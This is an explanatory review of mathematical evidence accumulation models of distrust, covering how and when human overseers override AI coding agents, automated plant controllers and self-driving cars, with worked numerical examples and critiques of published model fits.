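# Evidence accumulation models of distrust and when people override AI agents

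## Overrides, distrust and evidence accumulation models

Evidence accumulation models are mathematical models of decisions in which noisy evidence adds up over time and a person acts once the total reaches a threshold. Psychologists first used them for quick laboratory judgements, such as whether a word had appeared on a list. Some researchers now apply them to a slower decision, whether to override an automated system, which means stopping, rejecting or replacing what it is doing or proposes to do. The overseer is the person who watches the system and can override it. In these models, distrust is the quantity that adds up, defined as the overseer's running expectation that the system will fail or act against their wishes.

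Suppose a programmer is supervising an AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools rather than only giving answers. The agent edits files and runs tests, mostly well, but it sometimes opens the wrong file, repeats a test that has already passed, or renames a variable for no reason. The programmer lets six of these mistakes go and stops the agent at the seventh, which was no worse than the others. An account of overrides has to explain why the programmer stopped it then, and why a colleague who saw much the same mistakes from the same agent let it run all afternoon.

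Three views could explain why the programmer overrode the agent after the seventh slip. On the accumulation view, the first six slips had already brought the programmer's distrust close to the threshold, and the seventh pushed it over. On the momentary-trigger view, people override when a single observation is bad enough, whatever came before it, so the seventh slip must have looked worse to the programmer than it would to an outsider. On the attention-and-habit view, the timing depends mostly on whether the overseer is looking, what they usually do and how much effort it would take to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) links this to the "irony of automation", the observation that people find it harder to intervene reliably as a system becomes more capable.

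### Four kinds of override

The programmer could instead have overridden the agent by refusing a request for approval. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, by default asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Refusing such a request is a rejection, the kind of override that takes the least effort, because the person doesn't have to decide when to step in and only has to click. These requests are so frequent that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, so an approval is weak evidence of trust.

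Interrupting an AI agent demands more of the overseer than responding to a prompt, because the overseer has to notice the problem unaided and decide when to act. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a driver who halts a self-parking car until a group of preschoolers has passed, after which the automatic parking resumes. The driver might instead steer by hand for a while to keep the car off the unprotected ground around a tree.

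Herrmann's concept of intervention excludes giving up the system for good, because an intervention ends after a set time or event and the automated system then carries on. It also excludes emergency shutdowns, which end the process, and replacing or reconfiguring the AI, which changes the system itself. Herrmann argues that anyone who has to intervene repeatedly would do better to replace or reconfigure the AI. Someone who halts the parking system for preschoolers may be judging only that situation, while someone who abandons it is judging the system.

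It can be hard to tell, at the moment of an override, whether a person is taking over or giving up. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent, ten of them standard tasks and ten of their own choosing. On the standard tasks the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the human 1.6. The researchers sorted people into four groups by how often, how much and how late they stepped in, and by whether the agent got control back after each intervention. People in the "takeover" group stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the job themselves. Those in the "collaborative" group stepped in earlier and briefly, and consistently returned control. The "hands-on" group went back and forth with the agent, and the "hands-off" group hardly intervened at all. The groups are small, and the researchers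 chose how many there would be. Still, the recordings show that two people can intervene in the same way at the same step and mean different things by it.

Different kinds of override can even move in opposite directions. Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models and with Claude Code in early 2026. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%, a trend that Anthropic described as a "steady accumulation of trust". Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Distrust would therefore seem to fall with experience if measured by rejections, but rise if measured by interruptions. Part of the explanation may be that users who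 no longer approve each step can correct the agent only by interrupting it. Selection is also a concern, because the users with 750 sessions don't include anyone who gave up the tool earlier.

### Distrust and reliance

These figures describe behaviour, while distrust is a state of mind. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* is the standard treatment of the difference. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. Lee and See place trust in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not fully determine it. Operators may trust a controller and intend to use it but lack the time to switch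 it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

An override can happen without distrust. Herrmann describes a plant operator who receives an AI-generated warning that a pump needs replacing. The operator keeps a spare at hand and deliberately ignores the warning to find out whether the prediction is accurate. Users of web agents also change their minds. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) studies interruptions in which the user adds to, revises or retracts the request while the agent is working, even though the agent may have done nothing wrong. Huq, Wang and colleagues also recorded some interventions that happened for this reason. For example, participants asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and discovered that they had a preference only when they saw the agent going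 against it.

Lee and See use the established terms misuse, for relying on automation that is not fit for the task, and disuse, for rejecting automation that would have helped. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

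Lee and See define distrust as trust that falls short of what the automation can do, which is narrower than its meaning in accumulation models. By their definition, someone who correctly expects a bad agent to fail has well-calibrated trust. In an accumulation model, the same expectation counts as distrust whether or not the agent deserves it, because the model is meant to explain when people act, not whether they should have. Researchers cannot observe distrust directly, so they either ask people for ratings or infer the accumulated total from when people override. That inference needs a mathematical model of how the total changes over time.

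### The drift-diffusion model

The idea of adding up evidence until it reaches a limit comes from statistics. During the Second World War, Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis were analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how a decision problem they met there led Abraham Wald to a new kind of test, described in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). Conventional tests fix the number of observations in advance. In Wald's sequential test, the investigator takes observations one at a time, calculates how much more likely each would be under one hypothesis than under the other, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. The investigator accepts one hypothesis if the total reaches an upper limit, accepts the other if it reaches a lower limit, and otherwise keeps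 sampling. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

Ratcliff (1978), in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, used a process of this type to describe what happens in a person's mind when they judge whether a test word belongs to a memorised set. Ratcliff imagined comparing the test word with a remembered word feature by feature, using a counter that starts at some value Z. The counter goes up by one for each matching feature and down by one for each mismatch. If it reaches A, the person declares a match, and if it reaches zero, a non-match. Two comparisons with the same share of matching features can take very different times, because the matches may come early in one and late in the other.

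For the mathematics Ratcliff replaced the counter with a continuous process called diffusion. In a counter that moves by single steps, the average speed and the variability depend on each other. In a diffusion process they are separate quantities, and a researcher can estimate each. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, a review of accumulation models of traffic behaviour, write it in its common form:

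dD = v dt + σ dW

D is the evidence accumulated so far, which for an overseer is distrust. Over a very short time dt, D changes by v dt + σ dW. The drift v is the average rate at which evidence builds up. The noise term σ dW is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ² dt, so it is as likely to lower D as to raise it. The person acts when D reaches the threshold a. The starting point z is the level of D before the person has observed anything, so it can represent a prior bias. Non-decision time covers everything other than weighing evidence, such as taking in what is on the screen and moving a hand to the stop button.

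Ratcliff's version has two thresholds, one for each possible answer, and yields both the choice and the time it takes. That suits an overseer who must click yes or no on an approval prompt. A model with a single threshold yields only the time of one action. It suits an overseer who is watching an agent work, because letting the agent continue requires no response. Bontje and colleagues point out that with one threshold, only the distance between the starting point and the threshold affects the timing, so an overseer who begins suspicious and one who is quick to act look the same in the data.

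Many applications add parts to the basic model. At least seven of the models that Bontje and colleagues reviewed include a leak, which is the rate at which older evidence loses its influence on the total. Some have a threshold that falls over time.

### An override after twenty minutes

Suppose the programmer's agent takes ten actions a minute and gets one in ten slightly wrong. Each mistake adds 1 point to the programmer's distrust, and each correct action subtracts about 0.055 points. An average minute contains one mistake and nine correct actions, for a net gain of about 0.5 points. The number of mistakes varies from minute to minute, so the gain in any one minute has a standard deviation of about 1. The diffusion version of this tally has v = 0.5 per minute and σ = 1. The programmer's distrust starts at zero, and the programmer overrides the agent when it reaches a = 10.

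The mean time to the override is a/v, which is 20 minutes, but individual times vary widely. Statisticians also use the first time a noisy process reaches a limit to model how long patients survive or machines last. Under the formulas in *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025), this time has an inverse Gaussian distribution with variance aσ²/v³. Here the variance is 80, so the standard deviation is √80, or about 9 minutes.

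Override times have a long right tail. The most likely time is around minute 15, and half of all overrides come before about minute 18. Huang's *STAT253/317 Lecture 25* derives the chance that a drifting process has reached a given level by a given time. With these numbers, about 8% of overseers would have stepped in by minute 10, 59% by minute 20 and 97% by minute 40. Two programmers with the same threshold and equally good agents could easily step in at minute 11 and minute 29. For both, the last mistake before the override would have been worth 1 point, the same as each mistake they let pass.

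Changing one quantity at a time shows what each contributes:

| Change to the example | Mean time to override | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (a = 10, v = 0.5, σ = 1) | 20 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Overseer starts at 4 instead of 0 | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Threshold doubled to 20 | 40 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Drift halved to 0.25 | 40 minutes | 25 minutes |

A patient overseer (higher threshold) and an overseer who sees weaker evidence (lower drift) can have the same average override time, and only the spread of their times distinguishes them. Researchers therefore need many override times, preferably from the same person. These are scarce for some kinds of override, such as giving up a system for good, which most people do only once per system. Researchers usually pool data from different people to get enough override times, but differences between people also widen the spread,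 which can be mistaken for low drift. Bontje and colleagues note that most of the traffic publications that estimated parameters pooled their participants.

Adding a leak changes the result more than any row of the table does. If distrust fades at a rate of 0.1 per minute, it levels off around 5, where fading cancels the inflow, instead of climbing steadily to the threshold of 10. Only an unusually bad spell then pushes it over the threshold, so an agent with the same rate of mistakes might run for hours before the programmer overrides it.

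If an agent is better, so that its correct actions outweigh its mistakes, distrust tends to fall. With v = −0.1 per minute and the noise still at 1, most overseers never override the agent, but some do. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, give the probability that a process drifting away from its limit will ever reach it as exp(−2x₀μ/σ²), where x₀ is the initial distance and μ the speed of the drift away. With a distance of 10 and a speed of 0.1, this is exp(−2), or about 14%. Fewer than 1% of overseers would step in during the first 20 minutes, and about 9% within the first 100. Noise alone produces these overrides, when mistakes happen to fall close together. Someone who saw only the record of one such session would find a string of errors followed by an override, and would naturally conclude that the agent was bad.

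### Seconds and months

The time in the equation can cover either a single decision or a whole history of interaction, and much confusion in this field comes from mixing the two. In a single decision, a prompt appears, the overseer reads the proposed command, and evidence about that command builds over a few seconds towards "approve" or "reject". The total then resets before the next prompt. Over a history of interaction, every action the agent takes is one piece of evidence, and the total carries over from one action to the next for minutes or months, even through breaks in use. These histories can include many actions, since Anthropic puts the average time that people spend with Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

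In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 102 Colombian university students 30 written scenarios, some factual and some about personal relations, and asked for each one whether they would rather turn to an AI system or to a person. In a two-threshold model fitted to the choices and response times, the average drift was −1.26 for factual scenarios, towards the AI, and 0.70 for personal ones, towards the human. The starting point was 0.52, where 0.5 is neutral, so in the model the students had no general lean towards people or machines before a scenario appeared, and the content of the scenario drove their preference.

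That result concerns how people process a single question. The students received no advice and saw no errors, so they had no history from which distrust could have built up. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas nevertheless suggest that fast accumulation may help to explain why trust in AI collapses after a mistake. Their task could not test this suggestion, which extends a result about single questions to changes in trust from one interaction to the next.

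The two kinds of accumulation are logically independent. A programmer could accumulate evidence about each proposed command for three seconds and then forget all of it. Over an afternoon, this programmer would behave exactly as the momentary-trigger view predicts, rejecting any command that looked bad enough by itself. Another programmer might judge each command by a quick rule of thumb and still keep a tally of how many had gone wrong. The drift-diffusion model's success with decisions that take seconds is therefore no evidence that distrust accumulates over a working relationship.

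This limits what the large literature on accumulation can contribute. Bontje and colleagues reviewed 28 publications on road users who brake, cross, merge or overtake. Several comparisons favoured accumulation over a fixed delay or a threshold on momentary evidence, although accumulation models did not consistently beat other kinds of model. But these decisions concern a gap or an approaching car, and the review excludes takeovers from automated driving. Evidence for the longer span has to come from people who have used a system for a while, and the main candidates are models of plant operators and of drivers of automated cars.

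Two simplifications in the 20-minute example are also harder to justify over the longer span. Both are forms of stationarity, the assumption that the process producing the evidence and the rule for acting on it do not change over time. The first is that the threshold stays fixed, so a programmer who would act at 10 points in the morning would also act at 10 points late in the day, when tired and close to a deadline. The second is that the stream of evidence stays steady, so v and σ keep their values even when the developer updates the agent or the programmer gives it harder work. The proof by Wald and Wolfowitz relies on a similar assumption, since the two hypotheses in their test stay the same throughout. These assumptions are mild for a choice that takes three seconds, but a programmer who spends 20 hours a week with an agent will see many changes in both the threshold and the evidence.

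## Accumulated trust in plant operators

The case that trust accumulates over hours and days of use began with a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray asked operators to run the plant and let them choose between automatic and manual control. The operators' trust depended on how the automatic controllers had behaved in earlier trials as well as in the current one.

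### Trust that falls and recovers slowly

Each operator ran 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 at the end of every trial, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023). Lee's 1992 dissertation on four experiments with the plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that a fault affected trust over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. Trust fell gradually when a fault appeared and recovered gradually after it had gone, a pattern researchers call the inertia of trust.

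Lee and Moray described the ratings with a time-series equation. With E for the plant's performance (its output divided by its input) and F for the occurrence of a fault, it reads:

T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + A₁[E(t) + φ₂E(t − 1)] + A₂[F(t) + φ₃F(t − 1)] + a(t)

T(t) is trust after trial t, A₁ and A₂ are the weights on performance and faults, and a(t) is random noise. The model's memory comes mostly from φ₁, the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over into the current one. Trust would reflect only the current trial and the one before it if φ₁ were 0, and the effect of a fault would never fade if it were 1. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) reports that a value of 0.5 fitted the data well. At that value, trust accumulates with a fast leak, so a fault that lowers an operator's trust by 2 points would, leaving aside the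 lagged terms, still lower it by 1 point after the next trial and by half a point after the one following.

The ratings are good evidence that reported trust depends partly on past trust, but some of this inertia could come from the rating itself, since a person who answers the same question 60 times may stay close to their last answer. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that the equation doesn't explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these particular quantities, and that it applies only where someone can measure performance and faults as Lee and Moray did.

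Whether operators used the automation depended on how their trust in it compared with their self-confidence, meaning their confidence that they could run the plant by hand. They tended to choose automatic control when trust was the higher of the two and manual control when it was the lower. In Lee's second experiment, a time-series model with trust, self-confidence and a separate bias for each operator explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of the plant's three controllers. It also described the operators' choices in a third experiment with different faults. However, Gao and Lee point out that operators' use of the automation also depended on how much they had used it before. Some of the model's fit may therefore come from operators continuing what they were already doing.

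Newer experiments support the comparison between trust and self-confidence. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) ran one experiment on managing a warehouse and two on detecting hostile ships. In all three, the difference between trust and self-confidence was related to how much people used an automated aid. The relationship is loose, since people in a 2019 study Patton cites still used the automation some of the time when they trusted it less than themselves. In the first ship experiment, Patton asked about trust and self-confidence only at the end, so the answers cannot show whether distrust had built up before people stopped using the aid.

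### Decision field theory

A regression of this kind relates trust to the use of automation over whole trials, but it does not describe what happens in an operator's mind just before a switch. Gao and Lee took their account of that moment from decision field theory, a model of deliberation that Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. *Survey of decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Diederich, 2002) illustrates the theory with university staff choosing a medical insurance plan. A person's attention moves between the cost and the quality of each plan, each shift favours one plan or another, and the person chooses a plan when the preference for it reaches a threshold.

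For a plant operator, Gao and Lee imagine two possible faults. If the automation fails, relying on it costs 500 and manual control earns 200. If something impairs manual control instead, relying on the automation earns 500 and manual control costs 200. Suppose that the operator gives 40% of their attention to the first fault and 60% to the second. Automation is then worth 0.4 × (−500) + 0.6 × 500 = 100, and manual control is worth 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × (−200) = −40, a difference of 140 in favour of automation. In a moment spent thinking only about a failure of the automation, the difference would be −700. The preference for automation, P, adds up these differences:

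P(n) = (1 − s)P(n − 1) + d + ε(n)

Here d is the average difference, ε(n) is the fluctuation from shifting attention, and s is the leak, the share of the earlier preference that disappears at each step. The operator chooses automation if P rises above a threshold θ and manual control if P falls below −θ. When s = 0, none of the earlier preference is lost, as in the basic drift-diffusion model.

All of this happens within one decision, and the evidence is the operator's own thoughts about what might go wrong. Busemeyer and Diederich also assume that attention fluctuates in the same way throughout the deliberation, which is a form of stationarity. To apply the theory to a plant, Gao and Lee had to connect each decision with the next, because switching to manual control changes what the operator observes afterwards.

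### Beliefs, trust and self-confidence

Gao and Lee's model starts with what the operator believes about the automation's capability and, separately, about their own. While information is available, each belief moves towards the truth:

B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₁)[C(n − 1) − B(n − 1)]

C is the true capability, and b₁ describes how well the plant's interface conveys it. If b₁ is 1, the operator knows exactly how capable the automation was one step ago. If b₁ is 10, the operator's belief moves only a tenth of the remaining distance towards C at each step. When the operator has no information about a capability, such as their own manual skill while the automation is running, the belief drifts back towards its initial value.

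Trust T and self-confidence SC follow the two beliefs with a further delay:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n − 1) + s × B_A(n) + ε(n)

SC(n) = (1 − s)SC(n − 1) + s × B_M(n) + ε(n)

B_A is the belief about the automation and B_M the belief about manual control. Preference is the difference between trust and self-confidence, P = T − SC, so subtracting one equation from the other gives:

P(n) = (1 − s)P(n − 1) + s[B_A(n) − B_M(n)] + noise

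An operator using the automation keeps it on until P falls below −θ, and an operator running the plant by hand does not switch to it until P rises above +θ. In this model, the distrust that leads to an override is therefore relative to the operator's confidence in their own skill. If two operators trust a controller equally, the more self-confident one may take over while the other leaves it on.

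In the model, each operator learns about the automation at a constant rate, because b₁ does not depend on trust. But operators in Lee's fourth experiment monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it, which suggests that the rate does depend on trust. A trusting operator would then notice a new fault later than the model predicts.

### A takeover step by step

The model is easy to calculate by hand if there is no noise and the operator has perfect information. Gao and Lee set s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, and gave their simulated operators an initial preference of 0.3, a mild bias towards automation. Suppose a fault makes the automation less capable than the operator by 0.4. At the first step, P is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.05. The table shows this operator, another who faces a smaller fault, and the first operator again after the fault is repaired and the automation is more capable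 than the operator by 0.3.

| Step | P with a gap of −0.4 | P with a gap of −0.2 | P after the takeover, with a gap of +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3125 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.006 |
| 2 | −0.225 | −0.075 | 0.147 |
| 3 | −0.3125: operator takes over | −0.138 | 0.223 |
| 4 | | −0.169 | 0.262 |
| 5 | | −0.184 | 0.281: automation back on |

The operator facing the larger fault already trusts the automation less than their own ability at step 1, but does not take over until step 3. After the repair, trust is above self-confidence from step 2, but the operator keeps manual control until step 5. Both delays come from the memory in P and the distance between the two thresholds.

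The operator facing the smaller fault never takes over, because P approaches −0.2 and never reaches −0.27, however long the fault lasts. P is a leaky average of the gap between the two beliefs, so it settles at the size of the gap, whereas an unlimited sum would keep growing. With an unlimited sum, a gap of only −0.01 would take P from 0.3 past −0.27 after 58 steps, and operators would eventually take over from any automation slightly worse than themselves. Gao and Lee preferred the average for decisions that extend over a long time because they assumed that an operator's preference will eventually match the true difference. Some models of drivers use the unlimited sum instead.

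With s = 0.5, the latest observation has half the weight in the average, the one before it a quarter, and the last four together about 94%. A mistake made ten steps ago has practically no influence, so this model would not easily explain why someone stops an AI agent because of small slips spread over an afternoon. A single fault can also trigger an override. If P starts at 0.3, a gap worse than −0.84 takes it below −0.27 in one step, and to an observer this override would look just like a momentary trigger.

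Noise reduces the difference between the two faults in the table. Gao and Lee give a noise variance of 0.1 for trust and for self-confidence, but their threshold formula yields 0.27 only if the variance is 0.01. Even at 0.01, P would fluctuate around −0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the operator facing the smaller fault would probably take over within a few steps.

The equal thresholds at −θ and +θ are harder to defend. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual control when faults disabled the automatic controller. But when disturbances impaired manual control, very few switched to automation, and some kept manual control until the plant failed catastrophically. Engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than entering manual commands, so the effort of switching does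 not explain the difference. A higher threshold for returning control to the automation would produce this pattern, but so would self-confidence that hardly falls when manual control goes badly, or operators' lack of information about automation they had switched off.

### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from an experiment that See reported in 2002, in which 24 people operated a similar pasteurisation plant. They controlled two pumps and a heater, either automatically or by hand, and tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it. Each trial lasted four minutes and began in automatic mode, but the operators could switch at any time. Half of them heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and the other half heard unrelated noise. On the second day, six trials without faults were followed by ten with faults in either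 automatic or manual control, and the faults grew over the trials. The third day had the same structure, and half of the operators had the automation faults first while the other half had the manual faults first.

For each of the four combinations of sound and fault order, Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 trials. They compared the share of each trial that simulated and real operators spent in automatic control. The model explained 74% to 79% of the variance in each condition. Its trust values correlated with the operators' average ratings at 0.73 to 0.90. The correlations for self-confidence were less consistent, falling to 0.47 in one condition, mainly because one participant's self-confidence collapsed when a fault began.

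These percentages are high partly because Gao and Lee used a search to help choose parameters that fitted the same data. The results show that the model can reproduce this experiment, but not whether it could have predicted it. Gao and Lee also gave the model the timing and size of every fault. With that information, any model in which operators leave a failing controller and return to a working one would get much of the pattern right. Gao and Lee acknowledge that a good fit is not a sufficient test and ask for data from other tasks.

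A model that fits a driver's past reliance on automation well may still predict later reliance poorly. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, built a related model in which trust, perceived risk and workload each have a leak, and each driver has fixed thresholds for relying on the automation. When they fitted it to 16 people in a driving simulator, it matched whether the automation was on or off more than 80% of the time for 13 of them. For three of those 13, however, the fitted model never predicted a switch. For the seven drivers whom the model described best, they then estimated the parameters from the first half of each drive and predicted the second half. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 100%, and was above 80% for four of the seven.

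### Removing the threshold and the memory

Gao and Lee also changed one parameter at a time and recalculated the fit for the condition in which operators heard meaningful sounds and encountered the manual faults first. These runs are more informative than the overall fit because they show which parts of the model are needed to fit the data.

| Change to the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| None (s = 0.5, θ = 0.27, b₁ = 2) | 79% |
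| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| Much higher threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |
| Trust has no memory of its own (s = 1) | 77% |
| Trust never responds to new information (s = 0) | 38% |
| Beliefs match true capability one step earlier (b₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Beliefs hardly respond to capability (b₁ = 100) | 35% |

The model's fit depends far more on the threshold than on accumulation in trust. Without a threshold, the model fails almost completely. The simulated operators switch back and forth within a trial whenever noise changes whether trust exceeds self-confidence, whereas real operators spent nearly all or nearly none of a trial in automatic control. If the threshold is too high, the simulated operators never leave the mode they started in. Removing accumulation by setting s = 1 makes trust equal to the current belief plus noise, and the fit drops by only two percentage points.

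This weakens the case for accumulation, since a momentary trigger has a threshold too. The runs also do not show that the operators had a threshold on evidence in particular. To fit the data, a model needed something that kept operators in their current mode until there was a clear reason to leave it. A dislike of switching, or a habit of choosing one mode at the start of a trial and staying with it, could have had the same effect.

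However, the run with s = 1 still left some memory in the model. Because b₁ was still 2, beliefs moved only halfway from their previous value to the true capability at each step. In the run with b₁ = 1, beliefs kept none of their previous value while information was available, but trust kept half of its previous value. Apart from the noise and the periods without information, the two versions average past capability in exactly the same way, so it is not surprising that they fit almost equally well. Gao and Lee report no run with both s = 1 and b₁ = 1, in which the operator would have reacted only to the most recent capability.

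That run might not have settled the question either, because the automation's capability stayed the same throughout each trial and the faults grew gradually over ten trials. An operator who averaged the last few observations would have seen nearly the same thing as one who reacted only to the latest, and would have taken over at nearly the same time.

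## Accumulated distrust in drivers of automated cars

In *Accumulating distrust* (2022), Varshini Kamaraj and John Lee modeled drivers of automated cars with the unlimited sum that Gao and Lee had rejected for plant operators. They proposed that a driver keeps comparing how the car drives with how they would drive it. The differences add up as distrust, and the driver takes over when the total reaches a threshold. In *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024), Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, including Kamaraj and Lee, fitted this model to people in a driving simulator and then used it to train a car to drive in a way that provokes fewer overrides.

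### How often drivers take over unprompted

The model concerns takeovers that drivers start without a request from the car. Drawing on a 2018 study of everyday driving, Zhong and colleagues put the average at one such takeover every four miles, or one every four minutes at 60 mph.

Many of these takeovers probably have little to do with distrust. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers supervising cars that could steer and control their own speed. In about 60% of them, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for something like a red light. If the same share applied to the estimate of one takeover every four miles, drivers would take over for other reasons about once every ten miles. Wang and Zhou's recordings cover only the 20 seconds around each takeover, so they don't show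 how often drivers take over.

Drivers' own explanations fit the idea of a clash in driving style. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025), in *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, interviewed people who drive partly automated cars about why they switch the automation off or avoid it. The main reasons were discomfort with aggressive driving, doubts about what the car could detect, and a mismatch with their own way of driving. Some also mentioned their legal and moral responsibility for the car, a factor that Kamaraj and Lee's model does not include.

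### Adding up differences in driving

In the version that Zhong and colleagues used, distrust E changes at each time step t as follows:

E(t) = E(t − 1) + d × U(t) + 0.1 × ε(t)

U(t) is the current difference between the car's driving and the driver's own, and ε(t) is random noise with a mean of zero. The parameter d, which Zhong and colleagues call the drift rate, determines how quickly a given difference turns into distrust for a particular driver. E(0) is any distrust the driver has at the start of the journey. The model stops at the first takeover and does not describe when a driver would switch the automation back on.

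U is a weighted average of three quantities, each rescaled to run from about 0 to 1. The first is the difference between the distance the car keeps from the vehicle ahead and the distance the driver would keep. The second is the same comparison for speed relative to the vehicle ahead. The third is lateness, which is how much the remaining journey would overrun its target time at the car's current speed. The weights differ from driver to driver, so one person may care mostly about distance and another about arriving on time.

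Counting lateness as distrust is awkward. A car that drives needlessly slowly goes against its driver's wishes, but the calculation uses only the car's current speed, so a traffic jam adds to the total in the same way. A driver stuck in traffic may take over out of impatience while still thinking that the automation is working well.

Suppose that each step lasts 0.1 seconds, d is 1, the threshold is 50 and the driver starts with no distrust. If the car's driving differs from the driver's own by a constant amount, the takeover times are:

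| Constant difference U | Distrust added per second | Mean time to takeover | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 points | 17 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 0.1 | 1 point | 50 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 0.01 | 0.1 points | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 71 seconds |

The last column assumes that ε has a standard deviation of 1. Chance then matters much less in the first two rows than it did for the programmer and the AI agent. If two drivers of the same car take over at very different times, nearly all of the gap in the model must come from differences in their driving styles, weights, thresholds, starting points or values of d.

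### The simulator experiment

Zhong and colleagues recruited 48 people to drive a simulated two-lane highway with roadworks in the left lane. A vehicle ahead slowed down and then sped up. Each participant first drove manually, which established their own driving style, and then experienced aggressive and conservative automation. Each drive lasted about three minutes. In the automated drives, participants could switch the automation on or off at any time with a button on the steering wheel.

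The researchers asked participants to treat each drive as a trip to a work meeting and to arrive in under three minutes. Participants earned a cash bonus for arriving safely and on time. They lost part of it if they were late, and all of it if they crashed or broke the speed limit while driving manually. There were 34 takeovers, 19 from the conservative automation and 15 from the aggressive one. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the bonus gave people a reason to override a slow car even if they trusted it.

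The number of automated drives is unclear. The 48 participants should have produced 96, at two each, but Zhong and colleagues count 48 automated scenarios, of which 14 passed without a takeover. By their count, drivers took over in 71% of cases. If the other 48 drives took place and contained no takeovers, the figure would be 35%. The researchers excluded four takeovers that involved lane changes and one that came right at the start. They report 44 usable cases, but the remaining 29 takeovers and the 14 scenarios without one add up to 43.

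Zhong and colleagues fitted the model with approximate Bayesian computation, which replaces difficult probability calculations with simulation. They drew random values for d (between 0 and 2), the threshold (between 10 and 100), the starting point (between 0 and 10) and the weights. For each set of values, they simulated how distrust would build up and when the driver would take over. They kept the sets whose simulated takeovers came close to the observed ones, and treated those values as plausible given the data.

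The surviving starting points were spread almost evenly across the allowed range. Zhong and colleagues conclude that initial distrust has little effect on whether drivers intervene, but a more cautious reading is that the experiment could not measure initial distrust. A starting point between 0 and 10 makes little difference to how much distrust must rise when the threshold can be as high as 100. The surviving values of d and the threshold also tended to increase together, so the data do not determine either one precisely.

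The fit is weak evidence for the model. Each takeover provides only one time to fit, and the model has five free parameters (the third weight follows from the other two), so it can place a takeover almost anywhere in a three-minute drive. A more informative test would have fitted each participant's parameters to the aggressive drive and then predicted when they would take over from the conservative automation. Another problem is that drives without a takeover have no takeover time to compare with the simulated one. If the fit ignored these drives, the simulated drivers will be more likely to intervene than the participants were.

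Zhong and colleagues also report no trust ratings, so calling the accumulating quantity distrust is an interpretation. Yinsu Zhang, Tony McDonald and Ranjana Mehta did ask drivers about trust in another simulator study. According to UW-Madison's *What were they thinking?*, drivers who took over unprompted gave lower trust ratings and looked more at the control for disengaging the automation. But the researchers could not predict drivers' decisions from their gaze and brain activity. They were studying how taking over affects trust, so the takeovers may have partly caused the low ratings.

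### Distrust that never falls

None of the three parts of U can be negative, so good driving never reduces distrust. A car that drives exactly as the driver would adds nothing to the total, and only noise can lower it. Because the total can grow without limit, even a slight difference eventually leads to a takeover if it lasts. In the example, a difference of 0.01 leads to one after about eight minutes, so anyone who is happy to let an automated car drive for an hour must either have a very high threshold or drive almost exactly like the car.

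This may not matter much over three minutes, but over longer periods it conflicts with the experiments on plant operators, whose trust recovered gradually after a fault had gone. Jeevanandam and Jain, whose model of drivers includes a leak in trust, found signs of recovery within a single drive. Their simulated car never made an error, but they did not tell the participants this, and some still took over. Among the drivers whose ratings the model reproduced well, trust tended to fall in construction zones but rise steadily over the drive.

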